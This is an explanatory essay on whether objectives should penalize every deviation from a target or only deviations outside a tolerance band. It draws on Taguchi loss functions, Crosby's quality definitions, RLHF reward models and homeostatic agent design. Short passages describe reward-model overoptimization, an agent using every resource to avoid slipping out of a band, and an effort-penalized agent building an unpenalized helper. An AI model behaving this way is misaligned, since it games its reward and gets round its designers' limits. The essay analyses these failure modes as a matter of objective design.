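# Should AI objectives penalize deviation continuously or only outside a tolerance band?

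## What a tolerance band and a continuous penalty each ask for

An objective assigns a number to each possible outcome so that people or machines can rank them. Many objectives have a target, such as a shaft diameter, a room temperature or an answer length, and the designer has to decide which deviations from it to penalize. A continuous penalty counts every deviation as a loss, however small. A tolerance band is a range on either side of the target within which deviations carry no penalty, so the objective penalizes only outcomes outside it.

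Manufacturers have argued over this choice for decades. In *Understanding the Taguchi Loss Function*, Levinson (2024) contrasts the traditional "goalpost" model with the loss function of the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi. The goalpost model treats every part within specification as good and every part outside it as bad, while Taguchi's function assigns a loss that grows with the square of the deviation from the nominal value. People who train AI systems face the same choice, because they also have to assign a number to each outcome.

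### Scoring 101, 109 and 111

Suppose the target T is 100 and the tolerance band runs from 90 to 110. If the outcome y is 101, 109 or 111, its distance d from the target is 1, 9 or 11.

| Penalty | Formula | 101 | 109 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goalpost loss | 0 if d ≤ 10, otherwise a fixed amount c | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Dead-zone penalty | 0 if d ≤ 10, otherwise d − 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quadratic loss | k(y − T)² | 1 | 81 | 121 |

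The table uses c = 100 and k = 1, so the fixed penalty for any outcome beyond the limits equals the quadratic loss at a limit, 10 units from the target. The dead-zone penalty has its own scale, so its values are best compared within their own row.

Under goalpost loss, 101 and 109 are equally good, but the loss rises by 100 between 109 and 111. Quadratic loss rises by 80 between 101 and 109 and by 40 between 109 and 111, so the loss at 109 is closer to that of the reject at 111 than to that of the near-perfect part at 101. The dead-zone penalty equals goalpost loss inside the band. Outside the band, it is 1 at 111 and 10 at 120, while goalpost loss is 100 at both.

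A continuous penalty is zero only at the target and rises with every deviation from it. Quadratic loss is one example, and plain distance, d, is another. A mathematician would also call the dead-zone penalty continuous, because it has no jump at the edge, but it is not continuous in the sense used here, because it starts at the limit rather than at the target.

The shapes also lead to different decisions under risk. Suppose one process always yields 109, while another yields 100 half the time and 111 the other half. Goalpost loss averages 0 for the steady process and 50 for the variable one. Quadratic loss averages 81 for the steady process and 60.5 for the variable one. A manager minimizing average loss would therefore choose the steady process under goalpost loss and the variable one under quadratic loss.

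For some targets, only deviation in one direction matters. A ceiling U gives the penalty max(0, y − U), and a floor L gives max(0, L − y). With a ceiling of 110, all three outcomes score as they did in the dead-zone row, but an outcome of 20 now receives no penalty. In *TL-GRPO*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used floors, ceilings and two-sided ranges to train a language model to choose component sizes for analog circuits. One task required a gain above 79.14 decibels and a power draw below 17.77 microwatts. Each requirement earns a score of 1 when its limit is met. Past the limit, the score falls to 0 across a transition zone, along a quadratic curve below a floor and a cubic curve above a ceiling. For a range of 90 to 110 with transition zones 10 units wide, 101 and 109 would score 1, 111 would score 0.9³, or about 0.73, and everything beyond 120 would score 0. Under the power ceiling, a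 circuit that draws 10 microwatts scores the same as one that draws 17. An engineer who wants power as low as possible has a different objective, in effect a target of zero.

A loss can also be steeper on one side of the target than on the other. Kros and Mastrangelo (1998), in *Impact of Nonquadratic Loss in the Taguchi Design Methodology*, give the examples of filling a container and dosing a medicine, where too much and too little generally do different amounts of damage. The simplest way to account for this is to use one value of k below the target and another above it.

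Software for training simulated robots makes it easy to switch between some of these shapes. The library that *dm_control* (2020) describes has a function named tolerance, which returns 1 if a quantity lies within given bounds and 0 otherwise. If the user adds a margin, the value instead falls smoothly with distance outside the bounds. The first setting is goalpost loss expressed as a reward, and the second resembles a smooth dead-zone penalty.

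Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, go further and connect the band to the continuous penalty with a single dial. Their language model predicts how long a disruption on New York's transit system will last. If e is the error in minutes and δ the tolerance, one of their reward formulas is

reward = max(0, 1 − (e/δ)^α), with α at least 1.

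With δ = 10, errors of 1, 9 and 11 minutes get rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at α = 1, and almost exactly 1, about 0.65 and 0 at α = 10. As α grows without limit, the reward for every error inside the tolerance approaches 1, and the formula becomes pass or fail. Raising α therefore moves the reward gradually from a continuous penalty to a tolerance band, but only for errors inside the tolerance. Outside it the reward is 0 for every α, so an error of 11 minutes gets the same reward as an error of 500.

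### Bounded is one property, flat is another

A continuous penalty, like a tolerance band, gives an agent no reason to increase y without limit. Quadratic loss with its sign flipped is a reward, −k(y − T)², whose maximum is 0, reached at the target T = 100. An agent with this reward does very badly if it drives y to 200 or to a million. An objective that simply rewards y, with no target, is open-ended because it has no maximum.

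A bounded reward is one that cannot exceed a fixed maximum. A flat reward has a whole region of outcomes that earn the same. The inverted goalpost loss is both. The inverted quadratic loss has a maximum but no flat region, since 101 falls short of 100 and 100.1 does too, by less. (It has no minimum, which matters for some training methods but not for this distinction.)

A tolerance band and a continuous penalty can differ by a single setting in a reward formula. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a fusion experiment with a controller for the magnets that hold a plasma in shape. For each of three features of the shape, the reward depends on the distance between the actual and the desired position. One setting in the formula is the distance that still earns full reward, and any positive value would create a tolerance band.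 The experimenters set it to 0 centimetres. With their other constants, the reward for a distance of d centimetres is 2/(1 + 19^(d/8)), which has its maximum of 1 on target and falls with any deviation, to about 0.82 at 1 centimetre and 0.1 at 8 centimetres.

A saturating reward is bounded too, but its slope shrinks gradually toward zero without reaching it, so an improvement always adds something. An example is 1 − e^(−y/50), where higher y is better. Raising y from 0 to 50 adds 0.63 to the reward, and raising it from 100 to 150 adds less than 0.09. Outcomes of 101, 109 and 111 give rewards of 0.867, 0.887 and 0.891. A hard cap, min(y, C), instead rises one-for-one with y up to C and then stays flat.

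### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the idea with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat's reward has a tolerance band of 2 degrees either side of the target. It receives 1 when the temperature is within the band and 0 otherwise.

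The designer can write that rule down for a room, but nobody can write a comparable one for a good chatbot answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works around this. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot toward answers the reward model scores highly.

The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the trainers want. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remarks on British monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" to mean optimizing against a learned proxy past the point where doing so makes the true result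 worse. The proxy point is the proxy score at which the true result starts to get worse.

Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns higher proxy scores even on new examples, but the score no longer reflects what users want. Such a model typically gives long, confident, unhelpful answers.

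Trainers often hold overoptimization back by keeping the new model close to the old one. They measure closeness by KL divergence. If P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives output x, and Q(x) the probability that the original model gives it, the divergence is the sum over all outputs of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is 0 when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The usual objective is then

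expected reward − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β keeps the model nearer to where it began. This term is itself a continuous penalty, with the original model as its target. A trainer who fixed a maximum divergence and left the model free below it would be using a ceiling.

Unlike a shaft diameter, a reward model's score has no obvious target. Trainers know that a higher score is supposed to be better, but they don't know how high is enough. To put a tolerance band on the score, they have to choose a cap, and the natural cap is the proxy point, which they cannot observe directly.

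### Three places to put a band

A designer can put a tolerance band on an outcome in the world, on an agent's expected utility, or on the reward used in training. People arguing about tolerance go wrong when they apply a conclusion about one of these to another.

An agent rewarded for keeping an outcome y inside a tolerance band is still a maximizer, even though its reward is bounded and flat within the band. If the agent earns 1 when y lands between 90 and 110 and 0 otherwise, its expected utility, meaning the average of its possible rewards weighted by their probabilities, is the probability that y lands inside the band. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore choose a plan that succeeds 99.99% of the time over one that succeeds 99% of the time, even if the first plan requires a great deal of effort or causes a great deal of disruption, unless the objective also counts effort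 and disruption.

A band on expected utility changes how the agent chooses. An agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 could choose either of those plans. Such an agent is a satisficer, meaning that it takes an option that meets a threshold and does not look for the best one. A satisficer does not need a band on the outcome. It could measure its results by quadratic loss and accept any plan with an expected loss below 25, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 units.

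In training, the reward is a signal for changing a model, and its effect depends on the algorithm. Both Li and colleagues and Fang and colleagues build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. Suppose the three samples are 101, 109 and 111:

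| Reward in training | 101 | 109 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inside the band, 0 outside | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| −(y − T)² | +1.34 | −0.27 | −1.07 |

Training on the band pushes the model toward 109, while training on quadratic loss pushes it away. If every sample lands inside the band, all the rewards are equal, so each reward minus the average is zero and the group doesn't push the model in any direction. These effects don't determine what the finished model will do when it makes its own plans. A model trained on a flat reward may still prefer some values inside the band to others, because the reward only selected among the behaviours that turned up in training.

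Limits also appear in rules for when to act, which are not objectives. The reward for Lambert's thermostat has a band from 68°F to 72°F, but the control rule that Lambert suggests it might learn has no band. It turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A factory can instead have a continuous penalty and a rule with limits. Suppose it measures quadratic loss with k = 1, and replacing a bad part costs 100. Replacing a part with a perfect one is worthwhile only when the part's loss exceeds 100, which happens when it is more than 10 units off target. The limits of 90 and 110 reappear as a rule for replacing parts, but the factory still counts a loss of 81 on a part it ships at 109. So an engineer's use of limits is poor evidence that the engineer thinks everything inside them is equally good.

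### Where the two views part

Four questions divide people who favour a band from people who favour a continuous penalty.

The right penalty depends on whether deviation inside the limits does harm. If a part at 109 wears out sooner than a part at 101, the two zeros in the goalpost row are wrong. The penalty of 81 is wrong if nobody who uses the parts could ever notice the deviation.

When the measured quantity is a proxy, moving it the last part of the way to its best value may bring real improvement or may only exploit the proxy's errors. A tolerance band removes the incentive to make that last move, so it can limit overoptimization, but only if its edge is in the right place.

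An agent with several goals has to divide its effort among them. Effort it spends moving one quantity from 109 to 101 can't go toward another, perhaps one at 111. With a tolerance band, the agent can stop working on the first quantity once it is inside the band, whereas a continuous penalty gives the agent a reason to keep working on it until it reaches the target.

An agent inside the band gains nothing by moving further inward, so it may settle near the edge, at 109.9, where a slip of 0.2 would take it outside. A more capable agent might anticipate the slip and use every resource it can to make certain it never happens.

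## The case for penalizing every deviation

Taguchi's loss function rests on an unusual definition of quality. In 1986 he defined quality as "the loss a product causes to society after being shipped", excluding losses from the product's intrinsic functions. This loss includes repairs, wasted time, warranty claims and environmental damage, and a better product causes less of it. Joseph (2015), in *Quality Loss Functions for Nonnegative Variables and Their Applications*, contrasts this with the American consultant Philip Crosby's 1979 definition of quality as "conformance to requirements", which suggests that a part either has quality or lacks it. Under Taguchi's definition, meeting the specification doesn't determine how much loss a part will cause.

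Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, give the example of a resistor that should measure 5 ohms, with a tolerance of 0.10 ohm either way. A resistor of 5.099 ohms passes and one of 5.101 ohms fails, although their quality can hardly differ. They credit the general point to several people, including W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War. As far as they know, Taguchi was the first quality engineer to turn it into a measure of loss. Deming later taught Taguchi's loss function, mainly to move managers from meeting specifications to continually reducing variation around the target. Donald Wheeler, an American statistician who writes on process control, describes this aim as "on target with minimum variance".

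The limit's position is also somewhat accidental. Trip (1991), in *Taguchi Methods for Quality Engineering*, written at the electronics company Philips, calls specifications "rather random limits". Producers have them because they can't always hit the target, and the limits don't mark where harm begins.

The example of the two resistors is a good argument against goalpost loss, but it doesn't rule out a tolerance band. A dead-zone penalty is also almost the same for both resistors, because it has no jump at the limit. To show that a resistor of 5.099 ohms is worse than one of exactly 5, Taguchi's supporters need a claim about what happens inside the limits.

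### Why the loss is roughly a square

The usual argument uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth curve near a point from its height, slope and curvature there. Let L(y) be the true loss from a product that measures y, and suppose that it is lowest at the target T. Then

L(y) = L(T) + L′(T)(y − T) + ½L″(T)(y − T)² + higher-order terms.

L(T) is the loss that even a perfect product causes. It is the same for every y, so an engineer can measure losses from there and set it to zero. L′(T) is the slope at the lowest point of a smooth curve, so it is zero too. Close to the target the higher-order terms are small, which leaves

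L(y) ≈ k(y − T)², with k = ½L″(T).

An engineer can therefore use a parabola without knowing the true curve. Trip considers finding the exact curve practically impossible and a waste of energy. Taguchi doesn't seem to have started from the Taylor argument, though. Ben-Gal and Dror (2016) write in *Taguchi Method for Off-Line Quality Control* that he chose the quadratic on conceptual grounds and that the Taylor argument came from later works.

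The derivation has a gap because L″(T) can be zero. If resistors between 4.95 and 5.05 ohms cause no loss, the true curve is flat around the target, k is zero, and the approximation correctly gives no loss nearby. So the Taylor argument shows that loss grows with the square of the deviation if the curve bends at the target, which depends on the product.

Joseph offers a reason to expect that it often does. A target is frequently a compromise between people who want more of something and people who want less. Circuit boards have a coating called a solder mask, which keeps solder off certain areas and insulates the circuits. A thicker mask makes the board more reliable, so Joseph takes the customer's loss to be c₂/y, where y is the thickness. A thicker mask also uses more ink, so the manufacturer's loss is c₁y. The sum is lowest at T = √(c₂/c₁), and any other thickness adds a loss of

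c₁(y − T)²/y.

There is no flat stretch around the target, because a thinner mask always costs some reliability and a thicker one always costs some ink. For a flat stretch to exist, both sides would have to be indifferent over the same range. (Ink is a cost before shipping, so Joseph is departing slightly from Taguchi's definition.)

In Joseph's example, ink costs $100 a litre and a board measures 500 square centimetres, so each micron of mask thickness costs half a cent. If the target is 15 microns, the loss is 1.25 cents at 10 microns and about 0.63 cents at 20, so a mask that is too thin costs twice as much as one that is too thick by the same amount. At 14 microns the loss is less than 0.04 cents, so even when every deviation is penalized, the penalty for a small one can be negligible.

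### Putting a price on deviation

To use quadratic loss, a producer has to find k. Let Δ be the distance from the target to the specification limit, and let A be the loss from a product that sits exactly at the limit. Then A = kΔ², so

k = A/Δ².

Maghsoodloo and colleagues recommend the limit because producers usually know most about losses there, from customer complaints. *Taguchi Analysis* mentions another option, the deviation at which half of customers would complain or need warranty work.

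Suppose a resistor at the limit causes a loss of $0.30. Since Δ is 0.10 ohm, k is $30 per square ohm. The loss is then 7.5 cents for a resistor of 5.05 ohms, 29.4 cents for one of 5.099 ohms, and 30.6 cents for one of 5.101 ohms. Under goalpost loss with the same 30-cent charge, the losses would be 0, 0 and 30 cents.

These prices look more exact than they are. Joseph points out that k has no physical meaning in the quadratic formula, so engineers usually guess the loss at one value of y and calculate k from it. If the 30-cent loss occurred at 0.20 ohm from the target, k would be 7.5 and every calculated loss would be a quarter as large.

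A factory cares about the average loss over everything it makes. Let μ be the mean of its output and σ the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The deviation of one product is

y − T = (y − μ) + (μ − T).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (y − μ)², (μ − T)² and a cross term, 2(y − μ)(μ − T). The cross term averages to zero, because deviations above and below the mean cancel. The average of (y − μ)² is σ², so

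expected loss = k(σ² + (μ − T)²).

The loss has one part for spread and another for being off centre. Two processes for making the 5-ohm resistor could each produce resistances with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution.

| | Process A | Process B | Process B, recentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, in ohms | 5.00 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| Standard deviation, in ohms | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share outside the limits | 4.6% | 0.003% | practically none |
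| Average goalpost loss | 1.4 cents | 0.001 cents | practically none |
| Average quadratic loss | 7.5 cents | 11.1 cents | 0.3 cents |

A manager who minimizes goalpost loss has almost nothing to gain by recentring process B. Under quadratic loss, process B is worse than process A, but moving its mean by 0.06 ohm removes nearly all of its loss. Process A is already on target, so its owner can improve it only by reducing the spread, which is usually harder than moving the mean.

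This is why Taguchi's followers generally reduce variation first and centre the process afterwards. Settings that reduce the spread may also shift the mean, so an engineer who centred first might have to do it again. Trip describes an injection moulding experiment that separates the two steps, where the aim was for the plastic to shrink by a small and consistent amount. The experimenters tried eight combinations of seven machine settings, each under four combinations of conditions that are hard to control in production, such as humidity. Changing the holding time barely moved average shrinkage, from 2.3% to 2.2%, but it greatly changed the consistency. The mean was about 28 times the standard deviation at one holding time and only about one and a half times at the other. Holding pressure and gate size had little effect on consistency, but each moved the average between 2.5% and 2.0%. The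 experimenters could therefore fix the holding time to reduce variation, then adjust the average with pressure and gate size. Trip admits that sorting the settings into these groups took judgement.

The best mean is sometimes slightly off target. *Taguchi Analysis* gives the example of a process whose standard deviation grows in proportion to its mean. If c is the ratio between them and T is the target, expected loss is lowest at a mean of T/(1 + c²). With c at 0.1 and a target of 100, the best mean is about 99, because aiming slightly low reduces the loss from spread by more than it adds from missing the target.

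A producer using quadratic loss can stop reducing variation when further reductions would cost more than they save. Halving the standard deviation of process A would save 5.6 cents per resistor, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. Each further halving saves a quarter as much as the one before. *Taguchi Analysis* notes that stating the loss in dollars effectively persuades managers to care about variation in a process that already meets its specifications.

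Dollar figures can also lead managers to believe more than the evidence supports. Maghsoodloo and colleagues compare two cable suppliers whose samples all reached the minimum strength of 1,400 pounds per square inch. They use Taguchi's formula for cases where higher is better, k/y², and set the loss at $5,000 for a cable of minimum strength. The average loss is $3,855 per cable for one supplier and $2,701 for the other. They are right that the second supplier's cables are stronger and that a pass/fail test doesn't show this. But the same formula assigns a loss of $1,250, derived from the assumed curve rather than measured, to a cable that is twice as strong as required and might never break.

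### When small deviations add up

A deviation that is harmless in a single part can cause harm when the part is combined with others. Suppose a machine contains ten rods laid end to end, and each rod may be up to 0.1 mm too long or too short. If every rod is 0.05 mm too long, they all pass inspection, but the row is 0.5 mm too long.

Random errors accumulate more slowly than shared ones. As MIT's *Robust System Design*, a course for engineers, explains, the variances of parts add up when the parts vary independently, and the course warns students to check that they do. If n rods each have variance σ² and are all off centre by the same amount b, then the row has variance nσ² and is off centre by nb. Its expected loss is

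k(nσ² + n²b²).

If ten rods are joined end to end and their lengths vary independently, the expected squared error in the total length is ten times the variance of one rod plus a hundred times the square of any offset they share. The buyer may therefore care a great deal whether the rods are centred on the target length or all sit near the same limit. A tolerance band on each rod gives the supplier no reason to prefer centred rods, but a continuous penalty on each rod does.

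The buyer could also tighten the band, but to guarantee that the row is within 0.1 mm, each rod would have to be within 0.01 mm, which could be very expensive. Most of that precision would be wasted, because ten independent, well-centred rods almost never all err in the same direction by the full amount. The way small errors add up is the best reason for a continuous penalty inside the limits, since it applies even if no customer would notice the deviation in one part. The stories about Sony's televisions and Ford's transmissions that made Taguchi's view famous are attempts to show that deviations inside the limits do harm in practice.

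### Homeostatic agents

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas proposed objectives of the same form for AI agents. The model is homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as its temperature and water content near the levels it needs. Pihlakas would give an agent several goals, each with its own target, and combine them in one reward:

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

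The sum runs over the goals, and wᵢ is the weight of goal i. The weight has the same position as k in Taguchi's formula, but k is an estimate of financial loss, while the designer of an agent chooses the weights to influence what the agent does.

People who worry about agents that maximize a single quantity often point to side effects, such as a paperclip maximizer using up resources that people need for other things. Pihlakas adds that too much of a goal usually harms that same goal. A person needs water to live, but can die from drinking far too much. An objective that rewards water without limit is therefore wrong even if the agent damages nothing else. Pihlakas regards penalizing excess as stricter than asking an agent to optimize mildly, because a mild optimizer may stop adding to a pile but has no reason to correct an excess. Under the squared formula with a target of 100 paperclips,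 an agent that ends up with 130 scores as badly as one that ends up with 70.

Pihlakas makes an exception to this formula for money and other resources. An agent can store these ahead of need, so having more is generally useful. For them, Pihlakas suggests a reward that keeps rising but more and more slowly, such as a logarithm.

Pihlakas describes comfortable ranges, with an agent content to rest when all its goals are within range, but the formula has no ranges. With a target temperature of 37°C, it penalizes even 37.1°C. The difference may be slight in practice. With a weight of 1, going from 37.1°C to 37°C reduces the penalty by 0.01, while going from 39°C to 38°C reduces it by 3, so an agent with several goals, or with some penalty for acting, would usually leave the small error alone. An agent with free time and no penalty for acting would correct it. Critics add that even an agent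 penalized for effort could build a helper that isn't. A designer who wants a true range can use a dead-zone penalty, which penalizes the square of the distance beyond the range's edge.

The water example supports only part of the formula. It shows that the reward should fall when a quantity goes far above its target, which a dead-zone penalty also achieves. To justify penalizing small deviations, Pihlakas would need something like Joseph's argument about competing costs. The designer also has to know the target. Factory engineers usually have a drawing that gives it, but the right level of novelty or human happiness, two goals Pihlakas mentions, is much harder to state. Pihlakas accepts that if the target is badly chosen, the agent may neglect or harm that goal, and may damage its other goals while pursuing a level it can't reach.

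### One large deviation can outweigh everything else

The main objection to squared loss concerns large deviations, because the corresponding reward has no floor.

Suppose an agent has ten equally weighted goals, and its loss is the sum of their squared distances from target. Nine of them are 3 units off target and contribute 81 to the loss in total. The tenth is 100 units off and contributes 10,000. Moving the tenth goal one unit closer reduces the loss by 199, compared with 5 for any of the others. The agent would even let the other nine drift from 3 units off target to 30 if that brought the tenth from 100 to 40, since this adds 8,019 to the loss and removes 8,400.

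The feature that makes the agent attend to its most neglected goal also makes it easy to manipulate. Someone who can push one variable far out of range can decide what the agent works on, and someone who can credibly threaten to do so can demand a great deal in return for not doing it. Pihlakas lists this risk and gives the example of an adversary who creates dangers so that the agent has to protect something from them.

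Quality engineers met a harmless version of the problem long ago. The formula for the 5-ohm resistor assigns a loss of $3,000 to a 15-ohm resistor, which in practice someone would throw away. Taguchi therefore had a second version, which Marinković (2022) describes in *A New Family of Quality Loss Functions*. In this version, the loss follows the parabola up to the specification limit and then stays at a maximum, K, however far the product is from the target. This capped loss is nearly the reverse of a dead-zone penalty, which stays at zero inside the limits and grows only beyond them.

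In 1993 the statistician Fred Spiring replaced the sudden stop with a smooth curve, the reflected normal loss. It is a bell curve turned upside down:

L(y) = K(1 − e^(−(y − T)²/2γ²))

K is again the maximum loss, and γ sets how quickly the loss approaches it. Near the target, the curve is almost the same as quadratic loss with k = K/(2γ²). In *Applications of the Upside-Down Normal Loss Function*, Drain and Gough use a similar curve in product engineering and adjust its width according to the percentage of material that actually fails at the specification limits.

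Huber loss comes from statistics, where it keeps a few extreme measurements from dominating an estimate. It is quadratic up to a chosen distance δ from the target and linear beyond that. If d is the distance from the target, the loss is kd² when d is at most δ, and k(2δd − δ²) when d is larger. It still has no maximum, but beyond δ each further unit of deviation adds only 2kδ.

The next table compares the four shapes for k = 1, δ = 10 and K = 100, with γ² = 50 so that all four are nearly equal close to the target.

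| Distance from target | 1 | 9 | 11 | 100 | Gain from moving from 100 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss | 1 | 81 | 121 | 10,000 | 199 |
| Huber loss | 1 | 81 | 120 | 1,900 | 20 |
| Capped quadratic loss | 1 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reflected normal loss | 1 | 56 | 70 | 100 | almost 0 |

With Huber loss, the agent with ten goals would refuse the trade described above. Bringing the tenth goal from 100 to 40 now reduces the loss by only 1,200, while letting the other nine drift to 30 adds 4,419. An adversary can still increase the penalty by pushing the variable further, but only in proportion to the distance.

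Capping the loss completely limits the stakes, but it gives the agent little or no reason to bring a badly displaced variable part of the way back. The agent may therefore abandon a goal just when it most needs attention. A cap also makes the agent willing to gamble. If it must choose between a certain deviation of 11 and an even chance of 0 or 100, reflected normal loss is 70 for the certain option and averages 50 for the gamble, so the agent gambles. Under quadratic loss it would decline, because the certain option scores 121 and the gamble averages 5,000. It would also decline under Huber loss, where the figures are 120 and 950. For an agent that adversaries might target, Huber loss therefore seems the safer repair unless a large deviation really does no more harm than a moderate one, as with a resistor that will be thrown away in either case.

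In a factory, the choice among these shapes should follow from what deviations actually cost. Marinković takes up an example that Taguchi had used, with a target of 10, a limit 4 units away and a maximum loss of 150. The known losses were 17 at a value of 9 and 125 at a value of 7. Capped quadratic loss gives about 9 and 84, so it is too low at both points. Marinković's own formula is

L(y) = K(1 − [1 − ((y − T)/Δ)²]^β)

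up to the limit. It reduces to Taguchi's capped version when β is 1. With β at about 2.13 it gives 19 and 124. Two points are little evidence for any curve, and a formula with an adjustable exponent has an obvious advantage in fitting them. Still, the true loss in this example rises faster than Taguchi's parabola and levels off sooner. Marinković's general formula also has room for an interval around the target where the loss is zero, meant for deviations so small that the customer can't tell the difference.

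## The case for indifference within limits

A buyer and a supplier have to agree on which parts the buyer must accept and pay for, and limits make this easy. If a contract requires a hole to be one inch across, plus or minus a ten-thousandth of an inch, either side can measure the hole and see whether it meets the requirement.

In a 1985 BBC film, transcribed in Cherry's *Process Improvement Strategies*, Philip Crosby gives this hole as an example of a requirement, along with answering the phone before it rings three times. Crosby defines quality as conformance to requirements because he wants managers to be able to tell people exactly what to do. In IndustryWeek's *Philip Crosby*, he says that nobody can manage with "goodness" as the definition of quality, and that managers who talk of delighting the customer can't tell people what that means. Under his definition, a Mini that meets its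 requirements is as much a quality car as a Rolls-Royce that meets its own. *Three Experts on Quality Management* (Suarez, 1992), a guide for the US Navy, explains that for Crosby any product within its specifications is a quality product.

Crosby is strict about the limits. He rejects the "acceptable quality level", under which a factory plans for 1% or 2% of its products to be defective, and asks for zero defects. He also opposes the waivers that managers sign to ship parts that don't conform, and compares them to the way amateur golfers excuse their bad shots.

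Crosby can reply to Taguchi that if parts inside the limits cause trouble, the requirement was wrong and the company should tighten it. In the IndustryWeek interview he speaks of "carefully thought-out requirements" and expects a company to improve them as it learns. But the company has to find out about the trouble first. Crosby's main measure, the price of nonconformance, counts what a company spends because it did things wrong, such as rework and warranty repairs. If a part at 109 ruins a customer's machine a year after the warranty ends, the loss never appears in that figure.

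Limits can also be less objective than they look. In SPC for Excel's *Taguchi Loss Function* (2026), Bill McNeese recalls working in the early 1980s at a plant that retested any sample outside specifications. If the second sample passed, the staff attributed the first result to laboratory error and shipped the product. Strict limits encourage this because a tiny change in a measurement can decide whether the product ships. A price that fell gradually with distance from the target would give people less reason to retest, but the buyer and seller would have to agree on k, which sets how steeply the price falls.

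So limits are a good way to settle what a buyer must accept. The buyer may still prefer some acceptable parts to others, and a contract can include further terms. The buyer of the ten rods could accept any rod within 0.1 mm of its target length but require the average of each batch to be within 0.01 mm. That would keep the error the rods share from adding up to more than 0.1 mm, without the expense of making every rod accurate to 0.01 mm.

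### Differences nobody minds

A tolerance band is sometimes the right measure of loss. If the people in a room are equally happy at any temperature from 68°F to 72°F, a penalty for 71°F makes the heating system do work that benefits nobody.

A tolerance band from 68°F to 72°F is right only if people are indifferent between any two temperatures in it, including the two ends. Someone might not notice the change from 70°F to 71°F, or from 71°F to 72°F, and still notice that 72°F is warmer than 70°F. Evidence that people can't detect a change of one degree therefore supports a narrow band at most.

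People may also be indifferent to one effect of a deviation but care about another. Heating a room to 72°F in winter costs more than heating it to 68°F, even if both are equally comfortable. This is Joseph's point about competing costs. A tolerance band may therefore be correct for comfort but not for the whole objective, so the designer can apply it to comfort and count fuel separately.

### When nobody knows the exact target

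A single target can be more precise than anyone's knowledge of the ideal value. Suppose experts put the ideal value of some quantity anywhere from 95 to 105, and nobody can tell which of them is right. They would all agree that moving from 92 to 94 is an improvement, but they would disagree about moving from 98 to 102, which is an improvement if the ideal is 104 and a mistake if it is 96.

A designer could penalize only outcomes that every expert would count as deviations, by measuring each outcome's distance from the nearest proposed target. The result is a dead-zone penalty with a band from 95 to 105.

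This argument is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty about a target doesn't by itself make the loss flat. Suppose the designer can assign probabilities to the possible targets, and let m be their mean and τ² their variance. The expected quadratic loss at y is then

k((y − m)² + τ²).

The uncertainty adds kτ² to the expected loss of every outcome, so it doesn't change their order. If every target from 95 to 105 is equally likely and k is 1, the expected loss is about 8.3 at 100 and 12.3 at 102. The designer should still aim for 100 and count every deviation from it. Even a designer who refuses to assign probabilities has a reason to choose 100, since it can't be more than 5 units from the true target, while 104 could be 9 units away.

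Not knowing the target justifies a tolerance band mainly for a designer who won't assign probabilities to possible targets and doesn't want to guard against the worst case. For other designers, this uncertainty is a reason to distrust the size of a penalty near the target more than its direction.

### Room to choose by other criteria

A tolerance band scores all options within it equally, so a person or machine can choose among them for other reasons. Suppose a chemical plant can run a process in two ways. One hits the target of 100 exactly but brings a vessel close to its pressure limit. The other yields 104 at half the pressure. Quadratic loss with k = 1 is 0 for the first and 16 for the second, so an objective with no other term favours the dangerous setting. With a band from 90 to 110, the two are tied, and the operator can choose the safer one.

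The designer could keep the continuous penalty and add another for pressure. But the designer would then have to weigh pressure against deviation, and if the weight on pressure is too low, the plant will still run the dangerous setting. A band also requires a judgement about where its edges go, but customers can often make that judgement more easily than they can decide how much deviation a unit of pressure is worth.

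A tie between two settings is useful only if something else selects the safer one. If the machine's only objective is to keep the yield inside the band, it may choose either. The designer therefore has to add a second instruction, such as using the lowest pressure that keeps the yield inside the band. If no setting inside the band is safe, that instruction will select a dangerous one, and it would be better to limit the pressure and let the yield vary.

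### Simon's theory of satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected to economists' models of rational choice, in which a person knows the available options and their possible outcomes, assigns a value to each outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Simon saw no evidence that people make these calculations in complicated situations, or that they could.

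In Simon's simplest replacement, an outcome has a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. The person first picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. When options come up one at a time, the person takes the first that qualifies. If there are several goals, each has its own minimum, and an option has to meet all of them. Someone comparing jobs can require a certain salary and a tolerable climate without deciding how much salary they would give up for better weather.

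Looking for a good enough option can take far less effort than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen chess moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ different ways. By looking for moves that led to clearly won positions, rather than for the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two test positions.

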